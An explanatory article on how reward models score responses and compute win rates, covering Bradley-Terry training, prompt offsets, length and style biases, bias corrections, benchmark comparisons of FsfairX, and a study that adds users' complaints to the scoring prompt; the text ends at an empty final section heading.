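# Reward-Model Win Rates and How Conversation Context Changes Them

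## How a reward model compares two responses

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to grade text instead of writing it. It takes a conversation and a response as input and outputs one number, the score. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same request, in which someone has picked the better one. They first wanted such models for training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure behind ChatGPT and many later systems, the score substitutes for a human reader's approval, and training pushes the chatbot towards responses that score well. Researchers also use reward models as inexpensive evaluators. To compare two methods of producing responses, they score a response from each method to the same request and report how often one method's response scores higher.

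A user asks a chatbot for a Python script that draws a company's monthly sales as a bar chart, and the chatbot supplies a script of twenty lines. The user runs it and writes back that the y-axis has no label, and the chatbot replies with a single line of code that adds one. Each of these four messages is a turn. With u for the user's turns and m for the model's, the conversation is u₁, m₁, u₂, m₂, and a four-turn stretch that begins at any later point is uᵢ, mᵢ, uᵢ₊₁, mᵢ₊₁. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) use this notation in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They took such stretches from logs of real conversations and looked for the ones whose third turn expressed dissatisfaction. (The missing axis label is adapted from one of their examples.) A feedback message is a message in which the user says or implies what was wrong with the previous response, and that previous response is called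 the original response. Here u₂ is the feedback message and m₁ is the original response.

A reward model compares two responses, a and b, to a scoring prompt, x, which is the part of the conversation that the evaluator places before each response. The score of a is r(x, a).

### From choices to a score

In the usual procedure for collecting training data, human labellers see a prompt with two responses and say which they prefer, though some projects ask for the strength of the preference or for a ranking of several responses (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *RewardBench*). This produces training examples that each contain a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Labellers are asked to choose between responses rather than score them because people struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to pick one of two options (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF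 Workflow*). *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists automatic correctness checks and the judgments of other language models as sources of preference data, so "trained on human preferences" describes many reward models only loosely.

A reward model is an ordinary chat model with a different last layer. A language model converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and the last layer turns that list into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace this layer with a linear layer, which multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a single score. In the standard arrangement, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the linear layer reads only the last token's hidden state. Language models of this kind process text from left to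 right, so a hidden state can't depend on later tokens, and only the last one can reflect the entire text. Everything in the scoring prompt can therefore affect the score, but only through that last hidden state.

Before the reward model scores anything, software has to turn the conversation into a single string. A chat template joins the turns and inserts markers that show where each begins and whether the user or the assistant wrote it. Liu and colleagues used a reward model called FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. Its documentation, sfairXC's *FsfairX LLaMA3 RM v0.1* (2024), includes a few lines of code that pass a three-turn chat through the template and return one raw number as the score. The turns are a user message, an assistant message and another user message, so the text doesn't end with a response to grade, but the code still returns a score. The procedure doesn't check that the last turn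 is a response or that the earlier turns are complete.

Input length can matter too. In *Poolwise*, a study of how reward models select responses across many prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) formatted multi-turn conversations with each model's template, with the response as the last assistant turn. They cut inputs longer than 4,096 tokens down to that limit, starting from the end, where the response is.

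To set the weights, developers need a rule that connects two scores with one human choice. Nearly all use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It supposes that each item has a hidden strength and that the stronger item wins more often, in proportion to its share of the two strengths. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its score, the probability that a labeller prefers a to b is

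P(a preferred to b | x) = e^r(x, a) / (e^r(x, a) + e^r(x, b)) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose that a is a plotting script with labels on both axes, b is the script without them, and the model scores them 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82 of 100 labellers would choose a. The loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose a and 1.70 if the labeller chose b. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference has magnitude 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so the unexpected label corrects the two scores about four and a half times as strongly as the expected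 one. Training repeats this over the whole dataset, often only once. Dong and colleagues made a single pass when they trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the Meta chat model that FsfairX is also built on.

### The margin and the win rate

The margin is the difference r(x, a) − r(x, b), where both scores must come from the same scoring prompt. Response a wins when the margin is positive. Lambert and colleagues apply the same rule in RewardBench, where accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the winner is the response that people have verified as better.

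A pairwise win rate has the same arithmetic and no such check. A researcher has two methods of producing responses, for instance an old chatbot and a new one, and N requests. Each method responds to each request, the reward model scores all 2N responses, and

win rate of A over B = (number of requests on which r(x, a) > r(x, b)) / N.

Liu and colleagues report results of this form. Exact ties are rare because the scores are long decimals. Without ties, the win rate of B over A is 100 percent minus the win rate of A over B.

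A win rate ignores the size of the margins. If A's margins over B on four requests are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and −3.0, A's win rate is 75 percent. Yet the corresponding Bradley-Terry probabilities are 0.52, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.05, which average 0.41, so the reward model predicts that labellers would choose A's responses 41 percent of the time. The two figures differ because the win rate gives a near-tie the same weight as a large margin. A win rate can therefore change a lot when many small margins cross zero, and hardly at all when large margins shrink.

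### Why raw scores have no common zero

The loss depends on scores only through the margin, and this has a consequence for anyone who wants to compare scores across conversations. Take a trained reward model r and add to every score an amount c(x) that depends on the scoring prompt and not on the response:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

The margin between two responses under x is then

r′(x, a) − r′(x, b) = r(x, a) + c(x) − r(x, b) − c(x) = r(x, a) − r(x, b).

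Adding the same amount c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the margin between two of them, because the amount cancels. The winner, the predicted probability, and the loss on every training pair whose two responses share a prompt also stay the same. With c(x) = 40, the two scripts would score 42.0 and 40.5, and the model would fit the labellers' choices equally well. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) treat two reward functions that differ in this way as equivalent, and describe the ambiguity as a familiar under-specification of this family of models. The prompt offset is the part of the score that all responses to one prompt share.

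The offset matters when the context changes. Suppose script a scores 2.0 when the scoring prompt is the request alone, and −1.0 when the prompt also contains the complaint about the y-axis. The three-point fall may not mean that the complaint counts against a, because the longer text is a different prompt, x′, with its own offset. A reward model whose scores under x′ were all three points higher would have fitted the same preference data equally well, and a's score would not have fallen. Offsets don't affect the margin between two responses to the same prompt. If b scores 0.5 under the request alone and −0.4 with the complaint, a's margin over b goes from 1.5 to −0.6 whatever the offsets are, so the change of winner reflects how the model compares the two responses.

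The offset for each prompt is arbitrary in theory, but a single network computes all the scores with the same weights, so it cannot set each offset independently, and the level it settles on may well mean something. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found mixed evidence on this. They took six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and estimated how much of the variation in their scores lay between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated responses, the share between prompts was 34 to 64 percent for the models' scores but about zero for the human ratings, so much of the difference between raw scores there did not reflect what people thought of the responses. On an older set, HelpSteer, the human ratings did differ by prompt, with a share of 26 percent. For that set, the researchers subtracted from each score the average score of some reference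 responses to the same prompt, then kept the top 30 percent of all responses. For all six models, these responses were worse than the ones selected by raw score, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The level of a raw score can therefore carry information about quality, but how much it carries varies with the data and cannot be determined from the score alone.

Developers can constrain the offset in three ways. The first is to train on numerical ratings instead of pairs, as was done for three of those six models, because a loss that compares each score with a rating penalises a wrong level. Comparing responses across prompts would also help, because the margin between a response to x₁ and a response to x₂ contains c(x₁) − c(x₂), which does not cancel. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that theory never required both responses in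 a pair to answer the same prompt, and that mixed pairs can improve the labels because the two responses tend to differ more in quality. Rafailov and colleagues mention a third option, which is to shift the scores so that they average zero for every prompt. This sets a common zero by convention, but that zero depends on whose responses went into the average.

Common preference datasets contain little that would determine how the offset changes as a conversation grows. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *MUSIC* that most pairs in these datasets come from single-turn exchanges or from longer conversations that differ only in the final turn. Both responses in such a pair follow the same history, so labellers never judge whether a script is a better response to the request alone or to the request plus the complaint, and the reward model isn't trained on that comparison.

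### Reward models and LLM judges

The other common automatic evaluator is the LLM judge, a general-purpose large language model that a researcher instructs to compare or rate responses. Lambert reproduces a widely used set of instructions from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench. The judge receives a user's question and two responses, and must consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth while ignoring the responses' length and order. It must then give a short explanation, followed by a verdict for one side or a tie.

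The two evaluators differ in where the standard of quality comes from. A judge's standard lies at least partly in its instructions, and a researcher who wants it to treat a complaint as an amendment to the request can write a sentence to that effect. A reward model as described here has no slot for such a sentence. Its standard lies in its weights, and it has only the layout of the conversation to go by. The two also differ in what they see at one time. A judge in the MT-Bench style reads both responses together, whereas a reward model scores each without the other, so that the order of presentation cannot matter. (Dong and colleagues also trained a hybrid, which they call a preference model. It learns from labelled pairs as a reward model does, but it reads both responses at once and returns only the probability that the first is better. It gives no score to a single response.)

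Researchers choose reward models for evaluation mainly because they cost little. Dong and colleagues call human labels extremely expensive, beyond what open-source developers can usually afford. LLM judges cost less than people but are still expensive at scale. Liu and colleagues used their reward model for pairwise comparisons and an LLM judge for another part of the same study, where they judged only 500 of a benchmark's 1,024 questions because of the cost.

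Two recent papers suggest how much cheaper and faster a reward model may be than an LLM judge, although both tested "decision models", scoring models that did not learn from human preferences between responses. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) compared a decision model with an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, at finding mistakes in the steps of an AI agent's work. The decision model cost $0.06 to $0.73 per thousand items, and the judge cost $10.70 to $27.20. The median wait was about 0.3 seconds for the decision model and 7 to 10 seconds for the judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that three LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much as a decision model on the same grading tasks and took 30 to 220 times as long. A reward model should have a similar advantage because it reads the text once and writes nothing, but the exact ratios are specific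 to the systems tested.

The other advantage of a reward model is repeatability. It draws no random samples, so the same text gets the same score apart from rounding. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored three models on different hardware at a different numerical precision, the new scores correlated with the old at 0.9996 or above. An LLM judge usually generates its verdict with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier experiments in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature 1. Swapping the order of the two responses can also change a judge's verdict. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a project on automated peer review, dropped LLM judges from both training and evaluation for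 these two reasons.

Averaging repeated ratings makes a judge's scores more consistent but takes more computation. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten single-digit ratings per response from each of two commercial judges, and the averages still tied on 27 percent of same-prompt pairs for one judge and 36 percent for the other.

Consistency does not make a reward model's judgments correct. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found two that were almost perfectly consistent from run to run but strongly favoured responses in one position. A judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly consistent but useless. A reward model doesn't have this position bias, but it has learned others, such as a preference for longer responses, and will apply them just as consistently.

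### What goes into the scoring prompt

So far x has meant "the prompt", which is unambiguous when a request has no history. In the plotting conversation, the researcher has to choose what x includes, and each choice gives the reward model a different input.

If x is only the request u₁, the model compares a and b as first responses to somebody who wants a bar chart. The single line of code in m₂ would probably score poorly here, because it draws nothing on its own. If x is the whole history u₁, m₁, u₂, the conversation already contains a working script, and the same line is just what the user needs. A researcher can also combine u₁ and u₂ and leave out m₁. Liu and colleagues did this and compared the results with scores from the request alone, writing the two scores as RM({uᵢ, uᵢ₊₁, a}) and RM({uᵢ, a}). They reasoned that two user messages specify what the user wants more fully than one.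 But with m₁ left out, the user's complaint in u₂ is about a chart that appears nowhere in the text, and the model has to score the response without that context.

The template accepts all three scoring prompts, and the reward model produces a score with each, so the same thousand pairs of responses can yield three different win rates. The prompt offset cancels within each pair, so a gap between these win rates reflects changes in the margins. Those changes may or may not indicate which response is better.

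## How far the win rate tracks human preference

A win rate can misrepresent human preference because the percentage summarises the reward model's scores badly, or because the scores themselves differ from people's judgments. More data and better statistics help with the first problem but do little for the second, which depends on what the model learned in training.

### What the percentage leaves out

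A win rate counts even a tiny margin as a full win. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example from FsfairX, the reward model that Liu, Zhang and Choi used. The prompt was a question about why leaves change colour in autumn. One response was long, used bold type and included a made-up "autumn hormone", and the other was short and correct. FsfairX scored the false one −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that margin implies that 50.4 percent of labellers would choose the false response.

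When the margin between two responses' scores is small, rounding alone can reverse which one wins. Software usually scores responses in batches and pads the shorter ones to a common length, which slightly changes the rounding. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a strong reward model that agreed with the labels on 76.4 percent of 985 prompts when it scored responses one at a time, and on 77.6 percent when it scored them in batches of twenty. According to the post, an error of 1 to 3 percent is unavoidable on most results of this kind. Reward models that give good and bad responses similar scores are the most affected, so the RewardBench software now also reports the mean margin.

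The human win rate depends on how the researcher counts ties. People often find two responses equally good, whereas a reward model almost never gives them equal scores. Suppose that people prefer model A's response on 400 of 1,000 requests, prefer model B's on 300, and see no difference on the other 300. A's human win rate is 57 percent if the researcher drops the ties, 40 percent if only outright wins count, and 55 percent if a tie counts as half a win. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the responses of two anonymous models, counts a tie as half a win, as *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes. If the reward model agrees with every stated preference and also picks A on all 300 ties, perhaps because A writes longer responses, A's win rate under the reward model is 70 percent.

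The win rate also has sampling error, because the requests are only a sample. For a win rate p on N independent requests, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), and a 95 percent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. With 1,000 requests and a win rate near 50 percent, the interval extends 3.1 percentage points either way, so a result of 52 percent is compatible with no difference between the methods. Halving the error takes 4,000 requests. Requests from the same user or conversation are not independent, so with conversation logs the true error is probably larger than the formula gives.

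A different calculation applies when a researcher scores the same 1,000 pairs under two scoring prompts. Pairs whose winner stays the same add nothing to the change. If 60 pairs switch from B to A and 20 switch from A to B, A's win rate rises by 4 points, and the standard error of the rise is

√(60 + 20 − 40²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.009,

or 0.9 points. The 95 percent interval is then 4 points plus or minus 1.7. Two separate samples of 1,000 requests would have left an uncertainty of 4.4 points either way, too much to detect the same rise.

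With three or more methods, win rates can run in a circle. Here are the scores of three methods on three requests:

| Request | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart script | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cover letter | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Travel plan | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A beats B on the chart script and the travel plan, B beats C on the chart script and the cover letter, and C beats A on the cover letter and the travel plan. Each method has a 67 percent win rate over the next, so none is best. The scores rank the three methods consistently on each request, but a different majority of requests decides each comparison. A researcher who finds that A beats B and B beats C therefore still has to compare A with C. Average scores cannot form a circle like this (all three methods average 2 here), although a few requests with very large margins can dominate an average.

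### Checking single choices and whole rankings

RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, tests whether reward models can identify good responses. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether the response addresses the question) and ties. In every domain except ties, each prompt has one good response and three flawed ones, and the reward model earns a point only if it scores the good one highest. Random guessing would earn 25 percent, compared with 50 percent on a benchmark of pairs. Most of the prompts came from real users and were previously unpublished. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

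The highest average in the paper's table is 84.1, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. That model scored 98.4 on focus but only 66.3 on precise instruction following, where a typical prompt might require an emoji at the end of every sentence. These scores understate accuracy on pairs, because the model gets credit only when the good response beats all three others. A model that scores 66.3 gets at least 66.3 percent of the pairs right, and could get up to 88.8 percent right if each failure involves only one lost pair out of three.

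The ties domain deals with the forced choices described above. Its prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have many correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The Skywork model scored 81.2 on this domain. A pairwise win rate has no such check, so if one method tends to say "red" and the other "green", a small arbitrary preference for red would decide every comparison.

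RewardBench 2 mostly measures whether responses are correct rather than whether people prefer them. Programs checked whether responses followed the instructions, two language models had to agree on factual accuracy, and the researchers verified the mathematics by hand. Malik and colleagues chose this design because human votes are subjective. Across 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores still had a 0.89 correlation with how well the models agreed with human votes on another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations.

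In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built their benchmark from 16,038 Chatbot Arena comparisons between 20 chatbots, with votes from 6,120 people. They calculated both accuracy and rank correlation. Accuracy is the share of single comparisons, excluding ties, in which the reward model and the voter chose the same response. Rank correlation measures how closely the reward model's ranking of the 20 chatbots matches the human ranking, and is 100 when the orders are identical and about zero when they are unrelated.

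Accuracy and rank correlation can order evaluators very differently. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of all the evaluators, 56.6 percent, but the highest rank correlation of any reward model, 95.5. A baseline that scored responses by length alone had a higher accuracy, 59.8 percent, but a rank correlation of 33.5.

A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose that people prefer A's response on a share p of requests, and that the reward model agrees with them with probability q, regardless of which system wrote the preferred response. Its win rate for A is then

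qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = ½ + (2q − 1)(p − ½).

With p = 0.70 and q = 0.60, the win rate is 54 percent. A still leads, as it would for any q above one half, but its margin over 50 percent shrinks from 20 points to 4. More data can overcome errors of this kind. It takes about 600 requests to distinguish a 54 percent win rate from 50 percent, compared with about 25 for a 70 percent win rate. But more requests won't cancel the length baseline's errors, because it favours whichever system writes more and so its errors all push the win rate in one direction.

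Rank correlation is a more relevant check on a win rate between two systems than accuracy on single pairs. The win rate is skewed if the reward model's errors favour one system, and accuracy is a poor measure of that. Accuracy is also capped well below 100 percent when each comparison has only one person's vote. The best evaluator in the study, an ensemble of LLM judges, matched only 68.6 percent of the votes.

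A high rank correlation is weaker evidence than it may look. The 20 chatbots ranged from GPT-4o to models with 7 billion parameters, and ranking such different systems is easier than distinguishing two versions of one chatbot. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences, so a reward model could rank the systems perfectly and still produce a win rate of 54 percent where human judgments would produce 70 percent.

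Frick and colleagues recommend accuracy for judging reward models used in training. They used nine reward models to train copies of the same chatbot and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Accuracy was the best predictor of which copies people liked, and rank correlation predicted almost nothing. Each reward model chose the pairs from which the chatbot learned, so an error on one pair became a faulty training example, whereas errors in a win rate can cancel each other out.

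### Biases that favour one method

Length bias is the best documented of the reward-model errors that depend on which system wrote the response. Frick and colleagues measured the accuracy of 13 reward models on comparisons where the voter had preferred the shorter response. Accuracy ranged from 38.6 to 62.7 percent, and five of the models did worse than chance. Starling-RM-34B was 62.9 percent accurate overall but only 39.2 percent accurate on these comparisons. If a model's errors were unrelated to length, the two figures would be about the same.

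Such figures can't isolate the effect of length, because longer responses may also contain more information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote a response to add the feature, for example by padding it with redundant phrases or turning prose into a list, and then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that traces of rewriting would not distinguish them. They used 100 queries per feature and collected three human judgments on each pair. Four reward models and three LLM judges also evaluated the pairs.

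A reward model's strong preference for a feature is a bias only to the extent that people don't share it. The models preferred the structured version in 89.5 percent of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1 percent, but the preference for structure is less worrying because people liked structure too. The models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of those pairs. Disagreement exceeded 50 percent for vague responses and for responses full of jargon, and it averaged 39.4 percent over all five features (the fifth was sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user).

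The training data is part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the four reward models' training data, when only one response had a list-like structure, labellers chose it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models seem to have exaggerated weak patterns in their training data.

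Other biases affect whole families of chatbots. Zhu and colleagues used five reward models, including FsfairX, to score many chatbots' responses to the 805 questions of AlpacaEval, a standard test set. They compared the scores with the chatbots' Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena. An Elo rating summarises a chatbot's record of wins and losses, and the difference between two ratings implies an expected win rate, such as 50 percent for equal ratings or 64 percent for a 100-point lead. Chatbots with higher ratings generally received higher scores from all five reward models, but one small chatbot, Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, sometimes outscored much stronger ones.

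To measure this, the researchers divided the gap between the reward model's win rate and the Elo-based one by the larger of the two Elo-based win rates (the chatbot's or its opponent's). Against GPT-4o-mini, the result for FsfairX was 0.554. For example, if Elo ratings implied a 40 percent win rate for Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a mismatch of that size would mean that its win rate under FsfairX was about 73 percent. The results for the other four reward models ranged from 0.162 to 0.639.

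The overrated chatbots had all been through preference optimisation, a form of training on preferred and rejected responses, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that shared training methods or datasets caused the overrating. Surface style also plays some part. In the pairs they built from the two chatbots' responses, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in the responses the Skywork reward model chose as in those it rejected. The mismatch also varied with the type of request, from 0.322 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.894 for factual questions, so a different mix of requests could give the same two chatbots quite different win rates.

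A reward model may also favour responses from the chatbot it was built from. Malik and colleagues had reward models derived from three chatbot families (Tulu, Llama and Qwen) rank responses from eight chatbots to 977 prompts. Because every reward model ranked the same responses, the researchers could compare the rankings without knowing which responses were better. Reward models from each family placed that family's responses higher than the other reward models did. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it persisted when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. FsfairX derives from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a comparison between a Llama chatbot and one from another family needs a second evaluator built from a different base model.

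It takes only a small bias to move a win rate. Suppose that two methods write equally useful responses to ten requests, and that an unbiased reward model would give A these margins over B:

−2.0, −1.2, −0.8, −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 2.0.

A wins five of the ten. Suppose that A writes lists, B writes plain paragraphs, and the reward model adds 0.5 to the score of any list. Every margin rises by 0.5, the fourth and fifth become positive, and A's win rate goes from 50 to 70 percent although its responses are no more useful than before. More requests would not correct this error. With 1,000 in the same proportions, the 95 percent interval would be 67 to 73 percent. If B used lists too, the bonus would cancel. If all the original margins were ten times as large, none would change sign and the win rate would stay at 50 percent. The size of the error therefore depends on how differently the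 two methods write and how many of their comparisons are close.

Shinoda and colleagues found something similar in practice when they used FsfairX to label training pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They had an LLM judge compare the model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval. Training raised the model's win rate from 32.1 to 49.7 percent and made its responses about 20 percent longer. After adjusting for length, the win rate rose from 26.1 to 37.8 percent, a gain about a third smaller.

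### What the corrections recover

The simplest correction is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character. Locally weighted regression is more flexible. It estimates how scores rise with length in a set of responses and subtracts that trend. Both methods correct only for length and can penalise a response for being thorough.

Shinoda and colleagues intervened inside the reward model instead. They measured five features of each response: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and word overlap with the prompt. On 500 examples, they looked for neurons (individual units of the network) whose activity rose or fell with one of these features. When the reward model scores a new response, their method replaces the activity of each of these neurons with its median over the examples. This is meant to estimate what the score would be if the two responses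 did not differ in these features. In FsfairX, the method changes 1,900 of 2.2 million neurons.

They tested all three corrections on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect responses. In RM-Bench's easy comparisons the better response is also the more elaborately formatted one, and in its hard comparisons it is the plainer one. The figures are FsfairX's accuracy in percent:

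| Correction to FsfairX | RewardBench, better response longer | RewardBench, better response shorter | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 49.8 |
| Length penalty | 93.5 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 59.6 |
| Locally weighted regression | 93.5 | 86.0 | 59.6 | 80.1 |
| Intervention on neurons | 95.3 | 78.0 | 89.0 | 49.0 |

The intervention did no harm on the easy pairs, but it left the length bias of FsfairX almost untouched. On the hard comparisons, it helped the other reward model in the study somewhat more, from 45.7 to 47.6 percent, after changing ten times as many neurons. The two length corrections gained 7 to 8 points on pairs where the better response was shorter and lost less than 2 points on the others. On RM-Bench, however, the regression reversed the bias, and the corrected model did much better when the right response was plain than when it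 was elaborate. Its overall accuracy there hardly changed, at 71.3 percent before and after. Average accuracy can therefore stay the same when a correction replaces one bias with its opposite, and that change could reverse a win rate.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the reward model's final linear layer, which turns the hidden state into a score. The method first identifies which patterns in the hidden state go with named features such as length, confidence or sycophancy. For each feature, it calculates a change to the layer's weights that makes the score depend less on that pattern, and limits the change so that accuracy on a set of ordinary pairs doesn't fall too far. Given a new dataset, it estimates which features influence the scores most and applies the matching changes. This last step needs no human labels, so a researcher could run it on the same responses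 being compared.

The researchers tested BiasReducer on five reward models, though not on FsfairX. On the hard part of RM-Bench, average accuracy rose from 52.5 to 60.8 percent. On a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons in which style conflicts with the human choice, it rose from 32.8 to 50.8 percent. Results varied widely between models. One built on Mistral went from 20.3 to 56.1 percent, and a small one built on Qwen only from 22.9 to 39.7 percent. BiasReducer removes much of style's influence on such pairs, but the corrected models often do no better than guessing.

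The other option is to retrain the reward model. Zhu and colleagues add a constant to the scores of the overrated chatbot's responses so that its average win rate matches the one its Elo rating implies, then retrain the model on the relabelled pairs. This constant changes the margins because, unlike a prompt offset, it applies to only one side of each pair. The average gain on RM-Bench across five reward models was 0.74 points, though the model with the smallest original mismatch got slightly worse. The method needs human ratings of two chatbots, but the retrained model's win rates also moved closer to the Elo-based ones for two chatbots not used in the retraining.

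Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the models on pairs in which the rejected response had been rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, mostly because the models improved on vagueness and jargon. On structure, where the models had already been close to human taste, the correction overshot and disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent.

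### Where FsfairX stands

FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 dates from 2024, and newer reward models of about the same size do clearly better on some tests. The table compares it with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a model of similar size, and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a much larger one. Except in the last row, the figures are percentages and higher is better.

| Test | FsfairX | Comparison model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
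| RewardBench, all pairs | 86.7 | 96.6 (INF) | Shinoda and colleagues |
| RewardBench, better response shorter | 77.9 | 95.7 (INF) | Shinoda and colleagues |
| RewardBench, difficult chat pairs | 65.3 | 88.8 (Skywork) | Zhu and colleagues |
| RM-Bench, average | 67.7 | 69.9 (Skywork) | Zhu and colleagues |
| RM-Bench, hard | 44.9 | 47.5 (Skywork) | Zhu and colleagues |
| Mismatch with Elo ratings (lower is better) | 0.554 | 0.639 (Skywork) | Zhu and colleagues |

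FsfairX averages 67.7 on RM-Bench in one study and 71.3 in the other, so a difference of two or three points between papers means little. The gap of more than 23 points on difficult chat pairs is too large to discount in this way. These pairs are the closest in the table to a comparison between two plausible chatbot responses, and FsfairX gets about one in three wrong.

FsfairX is not among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list for RewardBench 2, the lowest of which scored 72.5. An earlier Skywork model of the same size scored 73.1 there, 11 points below its top-ranked successor, so reward models have improved further since the ones in the table. Frick and colleagues did not test FsfairX, so its rank correlation on their 20 chatbots is unknown. The nearest substitute is the strong positive correlation that Zhu and colleagues found between FsfairX's average scores and Elo ratings.

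A newer model would not be better in every respect. The Skywork model overrated Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO even more than FsfairX did, and was almost as weak on the hard part of RM-Bench. FsfairX's most distinctive fault is that its accuracy drops by 17 points when the better response is the shorter one, compared with 1 point for the INF model. A researcher using FsfairX should therefore also report the win rate on pairs of similar length when one method consistently writes longer responses than the other.

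## Adding the user's later message to the scoring prompt

Liu and colleagues used the reward model FsfairX to test whether a user's complaint helps a chatbot write a better response. They paired responses generated with the complaint in context with responses generated without it, then scored each pair twice, once with only the user's request in the scoring prompt and once with the complaint added. In one comparison over 1,000 conversations, the responses generated with the complaint won 19 percent of the time when the scoring prompt included only the request and 48 percent when it also included the complaint.

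### Finding the complaints

The conversations came from two public logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from Chatbot Arena. They tend to be short, and many involve edge cases or ill-defined tasks. WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their logs. These users brought longer and more complex everyday tasks.

The researchers sorted the user messages using an earlier scheme by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend. A message can contain positive feedback, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback. In the plotting conversation, a user giving negative feedback might rephrase the request, say only that the chart is wrong, say what to change, or ask for information the response left out.

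GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received each conversation with instructions and four worked examples, and labelled every user message after the first. To check its accuracy, the researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. Two of them independently labelled about half of these and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 on the choice between positive, negative and no feedback (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

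GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels much less closely. Only 29.9 percent of its negative labels matched the researchers' (18.7 percent with the instructions from the earlier work), and it found 58.2 percent of the messages they labelled negative. In a coarser test of whether a message contained any feedback, 61.1 percent of the messages it flagged did. Positive feedback is rare in these logs, so the 29.9 and 61.1 percent figures should be close, and Liu and colleagues do not explain the gap.

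If those rates carry over to the main experiment, only 300 to 610 of every 1,000 "feedback messages" contained feedback. Many of the rest were probably ordinary follow-ups. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a larger model, GPT-4o, to classify the user messages in WildChat. It labeled about 36 percent of the messages after the first as retrying a request with some feedback, and 55 percent as new requests. A user who gets a chart of monthly sales and then asks for one of monthly costs has not complained. But a chatbot given the second message may well produce a chart of costs, and a reward model given only the first message would correctly score that chart lower. Some of the shifts in win rate below may therefore come from changes of subject, and Liu and colleagues do not report results for genuine complaints separately.

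For each log, the researchers built 1,000 four-turn stretches from the messages that GPT-4o-mini labelled negative, each from a different conversation, and drew 1,000 random stretches for comparison. In LMSYS, requests that led to negative feedback had a lower mean quality score than random ones (0.231 compared with 0.311) on a rubric that covers qualities such as specificity and complexity. In WildChat, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.317 and 0.314. Few of the complaints can have been about refusals, because refusals made up less than 3 percent of responses in every sampled group.

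### Four responses and their writers

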